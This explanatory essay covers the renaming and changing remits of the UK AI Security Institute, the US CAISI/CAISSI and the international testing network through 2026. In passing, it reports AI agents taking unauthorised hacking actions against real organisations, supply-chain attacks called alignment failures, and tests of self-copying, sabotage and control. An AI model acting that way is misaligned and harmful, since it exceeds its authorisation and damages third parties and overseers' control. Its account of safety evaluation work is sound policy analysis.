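The founding paper's 2023 glossary defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, and AI security as protecting AI systems from attackers. In 2025 the government justified the word "security" by citing chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Under the 2023 glossary these are all safety risks, because in each case someone uses AI to harm other people. A "security institute" in the 2023 sense would have worked on preventing attacks such as the theft of model weights and the poisoning of training data. The government changed the meaning of "security" along with the institute's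 name, so nobody could have worked out the new remit from the old definitions.

### Can all the statements be true?

The UK government's 2025 announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, contains two statements that seem to conflict. It says AISI "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", but a few paragraphs later Kyle promises that its work "won't change". Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) told Parliament in a written statement, *AI Security Institute*, that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on".

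The three sentences are consistent if AISI had never put much effort into bias, and some evidence suggests it hadn't. AISI's blog lists about 25 posts from February 2024 up to the renaming, and none mentions bias or discrimination in its title or summary. The tests AISI described in May 2024 covered cyber-attacks, chemistry, biology, the abilities of AI agents and the strength of safeguards. Staff did measure bias at least once, in the study of career advice for teenagers, but no later title mentions it.

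This reading supports the ministers of 2025 but reflects badly on those of 2023. If AISI could stop working on bias without changing its work, it had done little to keep that part of the launch promise. Kyle's phrase about the priorities is also accurate only as a description of how staff spent their time. It is wrong about the official priorities, because the founding paper lists biased outputs and systemic discrimination in a box headed "Evaluation priorities".

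The press release that said the institute's work "won't change" also announced a new team on criminal misuse, so Kyle presumably meant that existing work would continue. Saying that the institute will not "focus" on bias leaves room for some work on it without promising any, since an institute could have one researcher in twenty working on bias and still not be focusing on it.

The mention of freedom of speech is odd, because none of the four priorities of 2023 included it. It makes more sense as a reassurance to people who had come to think "AI safety" meant censorship. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, suggested that Britain was aligning itself with the Trump administration, and pointed out that both countries had refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration that week. The British government said it refused because of concerns about global governance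 and national security. The evidence that the United States influenced the name is mostly timing and tone.

### Kyle's letter to Parliament

The fullest explanation of the change is a letter that Kyle (2025) sent on 24 February to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons committee on science and technology. He wrote that other parts of his department were responsible for bias. Their work included the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports developing ways to reduce bias and discrimination, and work on AI assurance, which is meant to ensure that the economy adopts AI safely and responsibly.

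The government therefore still supported work on bias, but the people doing it had less access to the models. AISI tests leading models before their release, and few outsiders can do that. A team with a grant from the Challenge would normally have to wait until a model was on sale, by which time employers might have built it into their hiring software. Losing early access matters less if the bias comes from how an employer sets up the tool, because no test before release would reveal it. AISI's founding paper already included plans for some social testing after release.

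Kyle also described new work, including research by the criminal misuse team with the Home Office, the interior ministry. He had told AISI to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed", which in practice included Chinese ones. The press release had said AISI would partner with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence. Kyle's letter described the two bodies' scientists as already working together, so the partnership built on existing ties.

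Near the end of the letter, Kyle cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report for the possibility that risks would come not only from people who misuse models but "from the models themselves". If security means protection against hostile people, such as criminals or foreign states, it doesn't cover risks from the models themselves. Meyer had read the announcement in roughly that way and wrote that AISI no longer appeared to be focusing on the potential for AI to run amok. The press release does not mention loss of control, so his inference was reasonable, but the letter and AISI's later work contradict it.

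### The work before and after

AISI grew under its new name. Its technical team had just over 30 researchers in May 2024. A profile on AISI's website lists more than 100 technical staff by late 2026, £66 million a year in funding and over £15 million for grants. The renaming was evidently not a cover for closing the institute. It is harder to tell whether its budget rose, because the founding paper promised to continue the 2024–25 level of funding every year until the end of the decade but did not state the amount.

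The table follows the main topics from the founding paper to the work that AISI had published by the end of October 2026.

| Topic | Founding paper, 2023 | Announcement and letter, 2025 | Published after the renaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyber-attacks | A priority | Central | Many cyber tests; studies of biological AI tools |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Only "cyber-criminality" in general | A new team | Tests of help with fraud; a plan against AI-made abuse images |
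| Bias and discrimination | A priority | Left to other programmes | No post on the subject |
| Persuasion and misinformation | A priority | A general reference to defending "democratic values" | Studies of voters, persuasion and flattery |
| Loss of control | A priority | In the letter, not in the press release | Tests of self-copying and sabotage; alignment grants |

AISI's blog shows that the institute continued to work on loss of control after the renaming, though the blog may be incomplete because staff may be unable to publish tests they run for a ministry or on an unreleased model. Less than a month after the renaming, AISI set out its approach to technical solutions for misuse and loss of control. That spring it released RepliBench, which tests whether a model can copy itself to other computers. Staff later built software for experiments in control (ways to contain a model that may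 not share its operator's aims) and examined several Claude models for misalignment. In February 2026 the Alignment Project, a grant programme, announced its first 60 projects, and new partners brought its total funding to £27 million.

AISI had an accident of this kind itself in 2026, when AI agents in a routine cyber test took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October it published an investigation into why one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, in which an intruder reaches a target through software that the target relies on. The test was meant to measure a security risk, the ability to hack, but staff described what went wrong as "alignment failures". An institute that interpreted "security" narrowly would still have had the hacking test, but might not have had the staff to explain the model's behaviour.

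AISI also continued its work on AI's effects on society, but under different headings. In October 2024 it invited applications for grants of up to £200,000 in "systemic AI safety". According to Meyer, its grant calls covered the manipulation of public opinion and bias in transport and emergency services. AISI announced 20 winners in April 2025, seven weeks after the renaming, in a post about "resilience". Its profile now lists "human influence" and "societal resilience" among its research areas. Staff have studied whether chatbots inform or misinform voters, published research on AI persuasion in the journal *Science*, and run a pilot study of how much AI helps people with common office tasks.

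AISI thus kept working on misinformation but dropped bias, the other social harm that the government named at the launch. This is probably because a minister can easily defend research on persuasion as security, since a hostile state could use a persuasive chatbot on British voters. Research on a hiring tool that marks women down is much harder to defend that way. The reason is probably not technical, because an experiment on persuasion and a test for bias need similar skills.

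### The move to the Cabinet Office

In July 2026 the government of a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which included AISI. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reported the decision on 21 July. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister, along with responsibility for AI strategy and the adoption of AI in public services.

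AISI moved along with the rest of AI policy when the UK government abolished its old department, for official reasons that had little to do with safety or security. The government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, says that the centre of government should concentrate on the prime minister's top priorities, and that a new AI Taskforce there would unlock AI's opportunities for "growth, prosperity and public sector transformation". The Institute for Government, a think tank, criticised the abolition, arguing that the old department had sensibly brought related policies together.

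The abolition also made the arrangement in Kyle's letter uncertain, because the letter had left bias to that department's programmes. According to the fact sheet, misinformation and online safety move to the culture ministry, and the equality office moves to the ministry for local government. It lists no new department for the Fairness Innovation Challenge or AI assurance. They may have moved with AI strategy, since a short fact sheet would not list every programme. Still, anyone who accepted Kyle's assurance in 2025 would now have to ask again who is responsible for bias.

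Officials still routinely used the word "safety". When AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, became its vice-chair in September 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) praised her work on "AI safety and security". In October the AI minister, Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, called the safety of the British public his "non-negotiable priority". AISI's entry on the government website uses neither word. It gives the institute's mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI, a description that would have fit equally well in 2023, before the name changed.

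By the end of November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham was citing the Security Institute's work to warn about loss of control. He told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", at which systems could build themselves without human control, and cited AISI's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). According to the summary in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026), the length of the cyber tasks that AI could complete on its own had been doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it was doubling in under five months, and the strongest models since then had improved faster still. A defence official could read these figures as a forecast of attacks on British networks, while Burnham used them to argue that humans must always keep control of AI. Since the same tests can be used for both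 purposes, the national-security and catastrophic-risk camps both have reason to support AISI under either name.

### Critics and defenders

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies AI's effects on people and society, objected most directly. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he said the government had explicitly cut bias from AISI's scope and risked leaving unaddressed a whole range of harms it had promised to tackle through AISI. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. These harms have already happened, unlike an AI-assisted biological attack. He also warned that neglecting them could turn the public against AI, which would defeat the government's aim of wider adoption.

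Kyle answered part of this in a letter ten days later, naming the programmes that would deal with bias. He did not address the promise, and nothing on AISI's blog suggests that anyone there has returned to the subject. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact added that if the government stopped asking what training data developers use, it would leave decisions about that data to the most powerful internet platforms.

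AI Now's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, made nearly the opposite complaint, that AISI might not take security seriously enough. She welcomed signs that it would look into the military use of frontier models. Attackers can exploit weaknesses in these models and may be able to extract sensitive data from them. But she feared that "under the banner of security" AISI would examine such systems superficially and clear them for use before they were ready. She wanted the government to keep evaluators separate from its partnerships with industry, but it had announced an agreement with Anthropic in the same press release that renamed the institute.

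AISI cannot easily follow that advice, because it tests unreleased models only when companies let it. But it has published unflattering results about its partners. In September 2026, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. This is decent evidence that partnership has not silenced AISI, but it provides little evidence about military systems, which were Khlaaf's subject and do not feature on AISI's public blog.

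AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, defended the change by saying that its focus had been on security "from the start". This is largely right as a description of the staff's work. The best argument for that focus is in the founding paper, which points out that only governments can run tests related to national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. A university can test whether a chatbot favours men without needing anyone's permission, but it cannot check the chatbot's answers against classified knowledge of weapons. It makes sense for a small public institute to do what nobody else can. The argument is weaker for unreleased models, because universities usually cannot test those for bias either.

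Another argument for the new name is that it protected the institute's work. *Alignment and Safety, Part One*, by the founding research director, blames the field's early association with work on bias for making the field easy to dismiss. Without that association, the institute could continue alignment research under a name that few politicians would attack. Later events are consistent with this argument. AISI grew, survived the abolition of its department and tested models jointly with its American counterpart. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

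None of this proves the name was responsible. Australia, Canada and Singapore still have AI *safety* institutes, and the United States works with all three, though writing guidance together takes less trust than handing over an unreleased model. The new name also did not guarantee access to models. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a Financial Times report from September 2026 that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, which the article still calls the "AI Safety Institute". AISI was set up without the power to regulate companies or decide whether they released a model, and the renaming did not change that. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asks whether the institute is still fit for purpose and describes it as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder.

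Observers disagree on whether the remit shrank. Birtwistle had seen the change as a cut. But the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, keeps a database of AI policies whose entry *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) says the new name reflects a "broader mandate" that covers both safety and security. Birtwistle and the OECD are each partly right, because the remit dropped bias and added crime. The entry wrongly implies that security was new, since AISI's founding paper states that both safety and security are in scope.

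### The international network drops "safety"

AISI belongs to a network of similar bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. They launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In their mission statement, the members planned to cooperate on research, testing, guidance and inclusion. By inclusion they meant sharing information and tools with countries at all levels of development (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

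A year later, at a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's headline was *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to "evolving priorities" and the need for the science of measurement to keep pace with AI. That explains why the members added "measurement" but not why they removed "safety". One likely reason is that the British and American members had both dropped the word from their own names earlier that year. Every member could accept "measurement", including those that still called themselves safety institutes.

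The members also describe the network's purpose differently. In the British press release, Narayan said the network's mission was to make trust "the foundation of progress". NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that the American centre takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (April 2026) used yet another label, calling the network's next gathering a meeting of "AI Security Institutes".

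The members' joint work is more uniform than these descriptions. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement about testing that the members published in February 2026. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, describe their methods so that others can repeat them, state how uncertain the results are, and write the main findings so that non-specialists can follow them. They should also consider different languages and cultures, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in Swahili. This keeps a little of the "inclusion" in the original mission.

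In July the members met in Seoul and completed their first joint guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which bears the network's new initials. It covers tests that score a model's answers without direct human judgement, often by having another model mark them. According to the Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), the guidance is for outside evaluators and organisations that assess models for governments and businesses. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes companion papers from three members. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems instead of only the models inside them. Canada's institute argued for publishing as much as possible about a test, except details that would help someone build a weapon or break a safeguard.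 France's institute advised evaluators with little time or money to ask first which decision a result could change. The members plan to work next on tests of AI agents.

The members have not agreed on whether an evaluation needs a risk model, an account of how what it measures could lead to real-world harm. Some of them also measure performance, where there may be no harm to describe. The old name might have made a risk model seem obviously necessary, since a safety institute tests for dangers. If a model scores 67% on a set of chemistry questions, an evaluator with a risk model has to explain how a novice could use those answers to make a poison, while an evaluator without one can publish the score as a guide for companies that want help in the laboratory.

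## What changed when the US institute lost the word safety

Less than four months after the British institute changed its name, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It kept most of its tests. It lost more in 2026, when two directors left and administration officials told it to stop publishing reports on models, but neither event coincided with a renaming. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but its list of tasks stayed almost the same.

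### What "safety" meant in 2024

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) inside NIST after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. In May 2024, as an international AI summit opened in Seoul, the department released the institute's strategy and presented it as the department's approach to "AI safety". Gina Raimondo, then Commerce secretary, also announced plans for a global network of safety institutes.

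The institute's agreements with companies show what it meant by safety in practice. In August 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced memorandums that would give the institute access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. Staff would study how to evaluate "capabilities and safety risks" and reduce those risks, and would work with the British institute to suggest safety improvements. NIST expected the research to cover "a range of risk areas" but did not list them.

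Each camp could interpret that range in its own way. NIST tied the agreements to the White House's 2023 commitments, whose list of red-teaming topics included bias, so a civil-rights advocate could expect tests for discrimination. In March 2024 the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had described a vision of reducing the risks of models and watermarking AI-made content so people could recognise it, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*. In November 2024 the institute also formed a taskforce with defence, energy and other officials to test models for dangers to national security.

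### The six tasks of June 2025

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new name on 3 June 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name. The statement gives CAISI six tasks, which the table compares with the institute's work in 2024.

| Task in June 2025 | Work in 2024 | Change |
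|---|---|---|
| Write guidelines on AI security and help industry with voluntary standards | Guidelines on AI safety | Kept, with "security" for "safety" |
| Make voluntary agreements with developers; run unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks | Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI; a national-security taskforce | Kept, but limited to "demonstrable" risks |
| Assess American and "adversary" systems, the adoption of foreign AI and international competition | Tests of American companies' models | Mostly new |
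| Look for backdoors, other weaknesses and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems | Tests for weaknesses in general | New target |
| Coordinate with defence, energy, homeland-security and intelligence bodies | The same taskforce | Kept |
| Oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation and secure US dominance of AI standards | Building a network of safety institutes | New aim for an existing international role |
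| None | Watermarks for AI-made content | Dropped from the list |

Concern about adversaries predated the task of ranking American models against a rival's. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, argued in a letter to Lutnick that the Trump administration's policy on Chinese models built on "robust actions" under Biden (Khanna 2026). But neither the 2024 agreements nor NIST's description of the US AISI included that task.

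Opposing foreign regulation looks like a new duty, as Nextgov also reported, and it is an awkward one for a testing body. If CAISI found that an American model was hard to hijack, a European regulator deciding whether to require stronger protection might doubt the finding. Even if it were accurate, the regulator would know that the centre also has orders to argue against such requirements.

The word "demonstrable" could have narrowed the tests more than it did. It suggests that the centre should not test for dangers that nobody has observed, which in 2025 included much of what the catastrophic-risk camp fears. That camp could answer that a test can itself demonstrate a risk. By late 2026, AI agents had broken into other companies' systems without being told to, so at least that risk was demonstrable on either reading.

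In the statement, Commerce used "evaluate" for several kinds of work. A chemist might check whether a model can help with a nerve agent, to evaluate a capability that may threaten national security. An economist might count how many foreign banks use Chinese models to evaluate adoption. An engineer might search a model for hidden instructions to evaluate its vulnerabilities, and a colleague might ask it about Taiwan to evaluate foreign influence. These people need different training and would report to different readers.

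Lutnick added another use of "evaluate" when he promised that CAISI would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation". Benchmarks can't measure innovation, so "evaluate" here probably means something like "appreciate" or "support". The promise also gives the centre two duties that can conflict. If its staff find a serious fault in an American product a week before launch, reporting it helps the public but may do little to enhance that company's innovation in the short run.

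### The complaint about censorship

Lutnick also said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". This does not clearly describe the US AISI, which had no power to regulate and which companies worked with voluntarily. By "regulations" Lutnick may have meant Biden's 2023 order, which used a defence law to make developers report on their most powerful models, but Trump had revoked that order in January 2025.

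The word "censorship" makes more sense if AI safety means control over speech, the idea Vance had attacked in Paris. The Commerce statement gives no example of the US AISI restricting anyone's speech. Lutnick then promised that AI systems would remain "secure to our national security standards", so he treated national security as a pretext in the old policy and a purpose in the new one.

### Carson's reading and Carvao's

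Some supporters of AI testing thought that little had changed. Brad Carson, president of the AI policy nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", in a statement quoted in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. He pointed to the centre's work on security vulnerabilities, model evaluation and the risks of domestic and foreign models. Carson also wanted Congress to give the centre more resources and authority, so he had reason to stress that both parties support the work. Trade groups liked the continuity for a different reason. CIO Dive reported that the Information Technology Industry Council praised the continued emphasis on voluntary testing.

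Carvao (2025) disagreed. In an opinion piece a month after the announcement, he wrote that language about governing AI is "never neutral". He saw the renaming as a sign of a deeper change in national priorities, away from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability and towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness.

Evidence from the following year about the tests themselves favours Carson. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the centre had kept testing, although people had expected it to turn from safety to acceleration. In May 2026 the centre made agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that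 were still unreleased.

The new agreements may even have given testers better access. Developers often supplied models with reduced or removed safeguards, so the centre could measure capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise have hidden. The agreements also allowed evaluators from across the government to test models in classified settings.

Carvao's reading fits the stated purposes better. In 2024 NIST announced agreements on "AI safety research". The 2026 announcement omits the word "safety" and lists an understanding of "international AI competition" among the benefits. By then CAISI had also renegotiated the older agreements to match its new instructions. A test of whether a model can help with biological weapons can be the same under both sets of agreements, but the official who reads the result may now want to know whether China's models are catching up.

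The centre's choice of topics had also changed. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave it seventeen tasks, and NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruitment page from December that year, describes some of the resulting work. Any safety institute might run some of the tests listed, which cover cyber, chemical and biological capabilities and resistance to prompt injection. The page also lists "measuring foreign political bias in models", which could include testing whether a model repeats Beijing's view of Taiwan. No item on the page concerns discrimination by sex or race, such as whether a model marks down women's résumés.

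Accountability, the other half of Carvao's prediction, did not decline immediately after the renaming. CAISI published its comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones four months later, and kept issuing reports and draft guidance until the following summer.

### A small budget and two short-lived directors

Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the centre's funds at about $15 million because it also counts a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years. Transformer calculated that the British institute had almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. ABC News put the American centre's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's. The two ratios are compatible because only Transformer counted the loan.

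In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to put the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) into law and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032. Members of both parties considered the amount too small but disagreed about how much was enough. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, called the sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would also change "Standards" to "Security" in the centre's name, keeping the initials CAISI.

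In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the centre, but he lasted only four days. Accounts of the reason differ. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department chose someone else while Burns was still completing his paperwork, and that an official thanked him for his willingness to serve. Transformer wrote that the White House intervened to remove him, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. That explanation is plausible because the administration had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military use of its models. However, it rests on anonymous or second-hand accounts.

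Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's science office, replaced him and resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks. The post was still vacant in November, and Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, was also running the centre.

The effect of this turnover on the work is hard to measure. Two people told Transformer that testing continued. But a centre with no legal powers needs someone senior who can persuade a company to hand over a model early or a minister to read the results. Fall was reportedly briefed on the abilities of Anthropic's most advanced models before the Commerce Department took them off the market in June, and his staff seem to have tested them days earlier. Transformer found that their evaluations had little influence on the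 decision and attributed it to a contest among the president's advisers and several business leaders.

Johnson's *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* gives a more favourable picture, reporting that the White House had elevated the centre's work as a key way to decide which models represent a step change in cyber and other abilities. Both accounts can be right, since officials may rely on the centre to measure how well a model hacks and then decide what to do about it without asking the people who ran the test.

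### The halt to public reports

On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the reasons unnamed sources gave: the pause was to last while the government carried out the order, and officials were increasingly worried that people could use advanced models for cyber-attacks or to develop biological weapons. The White House said only that many agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda.

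The order had also put the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, rather than CAISI, in charge of the new classified tests. The NSA's director would decide when to share results with developers and researchers. Some officials told the Journal that the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was among those who told CAISI to stop publishing. The Information reported that his office later refused to release documents on the testing framework.

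As with the testing framework, concern about misuse is a better reason to withhold the details of an attack than to withhold the overall result. The office of Senator Budd, a Republican, asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". It argued that open findings help other researchers and that the NSA and CAISI could work together.

The centre still published some assessments after the halt began. Six weeks in, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rated a new Chinese model well below the leading American ones at hacking. The centre also published an assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, which came out a week after the halt. ABC News's November report that the centre had "stopped publishing its research" was therefore too broad.

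Reports on American models had probably become rarer before June 2026. NIST lists two joint tests with the British institute from the US AISI period, both of unreleased American models. From the CAISI period, it lists evaluations of DeepSeek's models in 2025 and 2026. This follows from the June 2025 task list, which made adversaries' systems a separate subject. A buyer choosing between two American products would have learned more from the 2024 reports than from the later ones.

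Khanna complained in August that the centre had also stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The AI Action Plan had told it to publish such evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves officials free to decide against publishing. His letter asked Lutnick for the specific justification for this and the other changes. Khanna, a Democrat, was asking a Republican administration to resume a test for political slant that it had ordered itself.

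### Reporting to the White House

Two former government officials told the Associated Press, in a story ABC News carried on 8 November, that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre is still formally part of the Commerce Department. Critics fear that political staff could alter or play down its findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre attention and money.

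Britain's AISI is now in the Cabinet Office, and its former chief technology officer has advised the prime minister on AI, yet it still publishes unflattering results about American companies' models. A testing body can therefore work close to a head of government without being silenced. The American arrangement is more worrying because it is informal, so outsiders cannot see who may change a report, and because officials had already stopped the centre's reports once.

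The effect on the tests would be hard to detect from outside. Transformer noticed that OpenAI and Anthropic, in the documents for their 2026 models, credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. The American centre, with a third of the staff, may have found less. It may also have reported its findings privately or worked in classified settings, which its agreements allow. Public reports would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

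### A third name for the same tasks

By late November 2026 the centre's website used the name CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the six tasks of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI" throughout and "NIST staff" in place of the name of one NIST laboratory. The tasks still include cyber, biological and chemical tests, assessing adversaries and opposing foreign regulation. A news item further down the page still calls the centre CAISI, and the page's web address still contains "aisi".

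Its guidance has continued in the same way. Early in 2026, as CAISI, it asked for comments on a draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. On 24 November, as CAISSI, it asked for comments until 22 February on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The centre and its partners use "uplift" for more than one purpose. Scale AI was interested in novices' gains in dangerous chemistry, while the 2025 recruitment page mentions "uplift studies" of productivity at work. Both require the same kind of trial, so good guidance could help both biosecurity officials and office managers.

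### Names, money and orders

The centre's changes of name and content are unusually easy to tell apart because they happened at different times. In June 2026, before the centre changed its name, a single instruction removed most of its public reporting on models. The name change that autumn left its tasks almost the same. This timing suggests that the name was not the main cause of the change in content.

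The effect of the June 2025 renaming is harder to judge because Lutnick changed the name and the task list on the same day. The new tasks did affect the work, as the attention to Chinese models shows. But Lutnick could have given the same orders to an institute with "safety" in its name, and the AI Action Plan added further tasks a month later without another renaming. The new name may have made the orders easier to give, because an official who wanted to drop work on watermarks or discrimination would have met more objections at a "safety institute" than at a centre for "standards and innovation". That effect is plausible, and Carvao's argument depends on something like it, but it can't be tested without a comparable institute that kept its name.

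The new name may also have protected the tests. The Trump administration was hostile to "AI safety", and the centre signed agreements with three more companies under a more acceptable name. Neither Carson nor Carvao raised this possibility in 2025. If it is right, the renaming preserved the work that the catastrophic-risk camp cared about most, although the camp would have preferred to keep the old name.

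The centre's budget affects how much it can do more than what kind of work it does. With $15 million it can test a few leading models for a few dangers, and with $100 million it could test more of them, more often. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that $20 million a year would let it do much the same as now, "maybe a little bit better". The reports stopped in June, and no budget change explains why.

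Control over publication explains more of what changed than the name or the budget does. When the centre could publish, a hospital, a senator and a rival laboratory could all use its results, whatever the centre was called. Once officials kept the results inside the government, only those officials could act on them. Obernolte's bill would make the centre harder to abolish and set its director's tasks in law. But unless the law also required publication, a future director with five times the staff could still receive the same instruction as in June 2026.

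## The US order to call AI Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. It requires federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The American testing centre, which became CAISSI that autumn, is one of many offices that have changed their wording. The order renames the whole technology without changing which systems the law covers. But researchers and campaigners were already using "superintelligence" to mean AI far beyond human ability, and some of them want governments to ban it.

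### What the order changes

The order applies to official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory documents, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's summary, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Existing statutes, regulations, presidential orders, contracts and grants keep their wording until someone amends them. The June order on testing new models therefore still has "Artificial Intelligence" in its title, but an agency writing a press release about it should call the subject SI.

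The order uses the existing federal definition of artificial intelligence, in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code. It defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment, for objectives that people have set. A spam filter fits this definition. Its maker sets the objective of keeping junk out of an inbox, the filter predicts whether a message is junk, and it changes a virtual environment by moving the message to another folder. Under the statute, AI systems also use their inputs to perceive their environment, as civic-source's *15 U.S.C. § 9401* shows. This condition may exclude a pocket calculator, but a spam filter meets it because it reads incoming messages.

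The order also gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to propose legislation. According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, the proposal had to address a federal definition of "super intelligence", possible changes to references to AI in existing statutes, and any further executive action. The deadline was 28 November, and it is unclear whether Kratsios met it. His proposal would have no legal force until Congress passed it.

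If the drafters keep the present definition, Congress would be changing only a name. If they define Super Intelligence narrowly, as something more capable than ordinary AI, a law that funds "artificial intelligence" research might no longer cover the work it was meant to fund unless Congress also kept the old term. Wiley Rein expects the proposal to build on a speech that Kratsios gave to the UN Security Council on 23 September. He praised the technology's economic and scientific promise, opposed new international bodies that might constrain it, and described American work on testing and cybersecurity. These policy aims give little idea of which systems a new definition would include.

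### The reasons for the new name

Trump had tried out the name a week earlier at the UN General Assembly, where he complained that the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that "super intelligence" got 65% of more than 50,000 votes. Keeping the old name wasn't an option, so we can't tell from the vote whether his followers wanted a change.

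*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the order's argument for the new term at length. The order states that today's frontier systems far exceed what anyone envisioned when the term "artificial intelligence" came into use. (The computer scientist John McCarthy used it in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop.) It also states that these systems do more than imitate parts of human intelligence, and increasingly amplify people's ingenuity in science, medicine and other fields. Guy Zidkia, who runs the company mylo AI, similarly told Giella that the new term acknowledges the direction in which the industry is already moving.

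This argument has some merit, since a name from 1955 poorly describes what the best models can now do. But it would justify a special name only for the most capable models, and the order gives that name to every system the definition covers, including spam filters.

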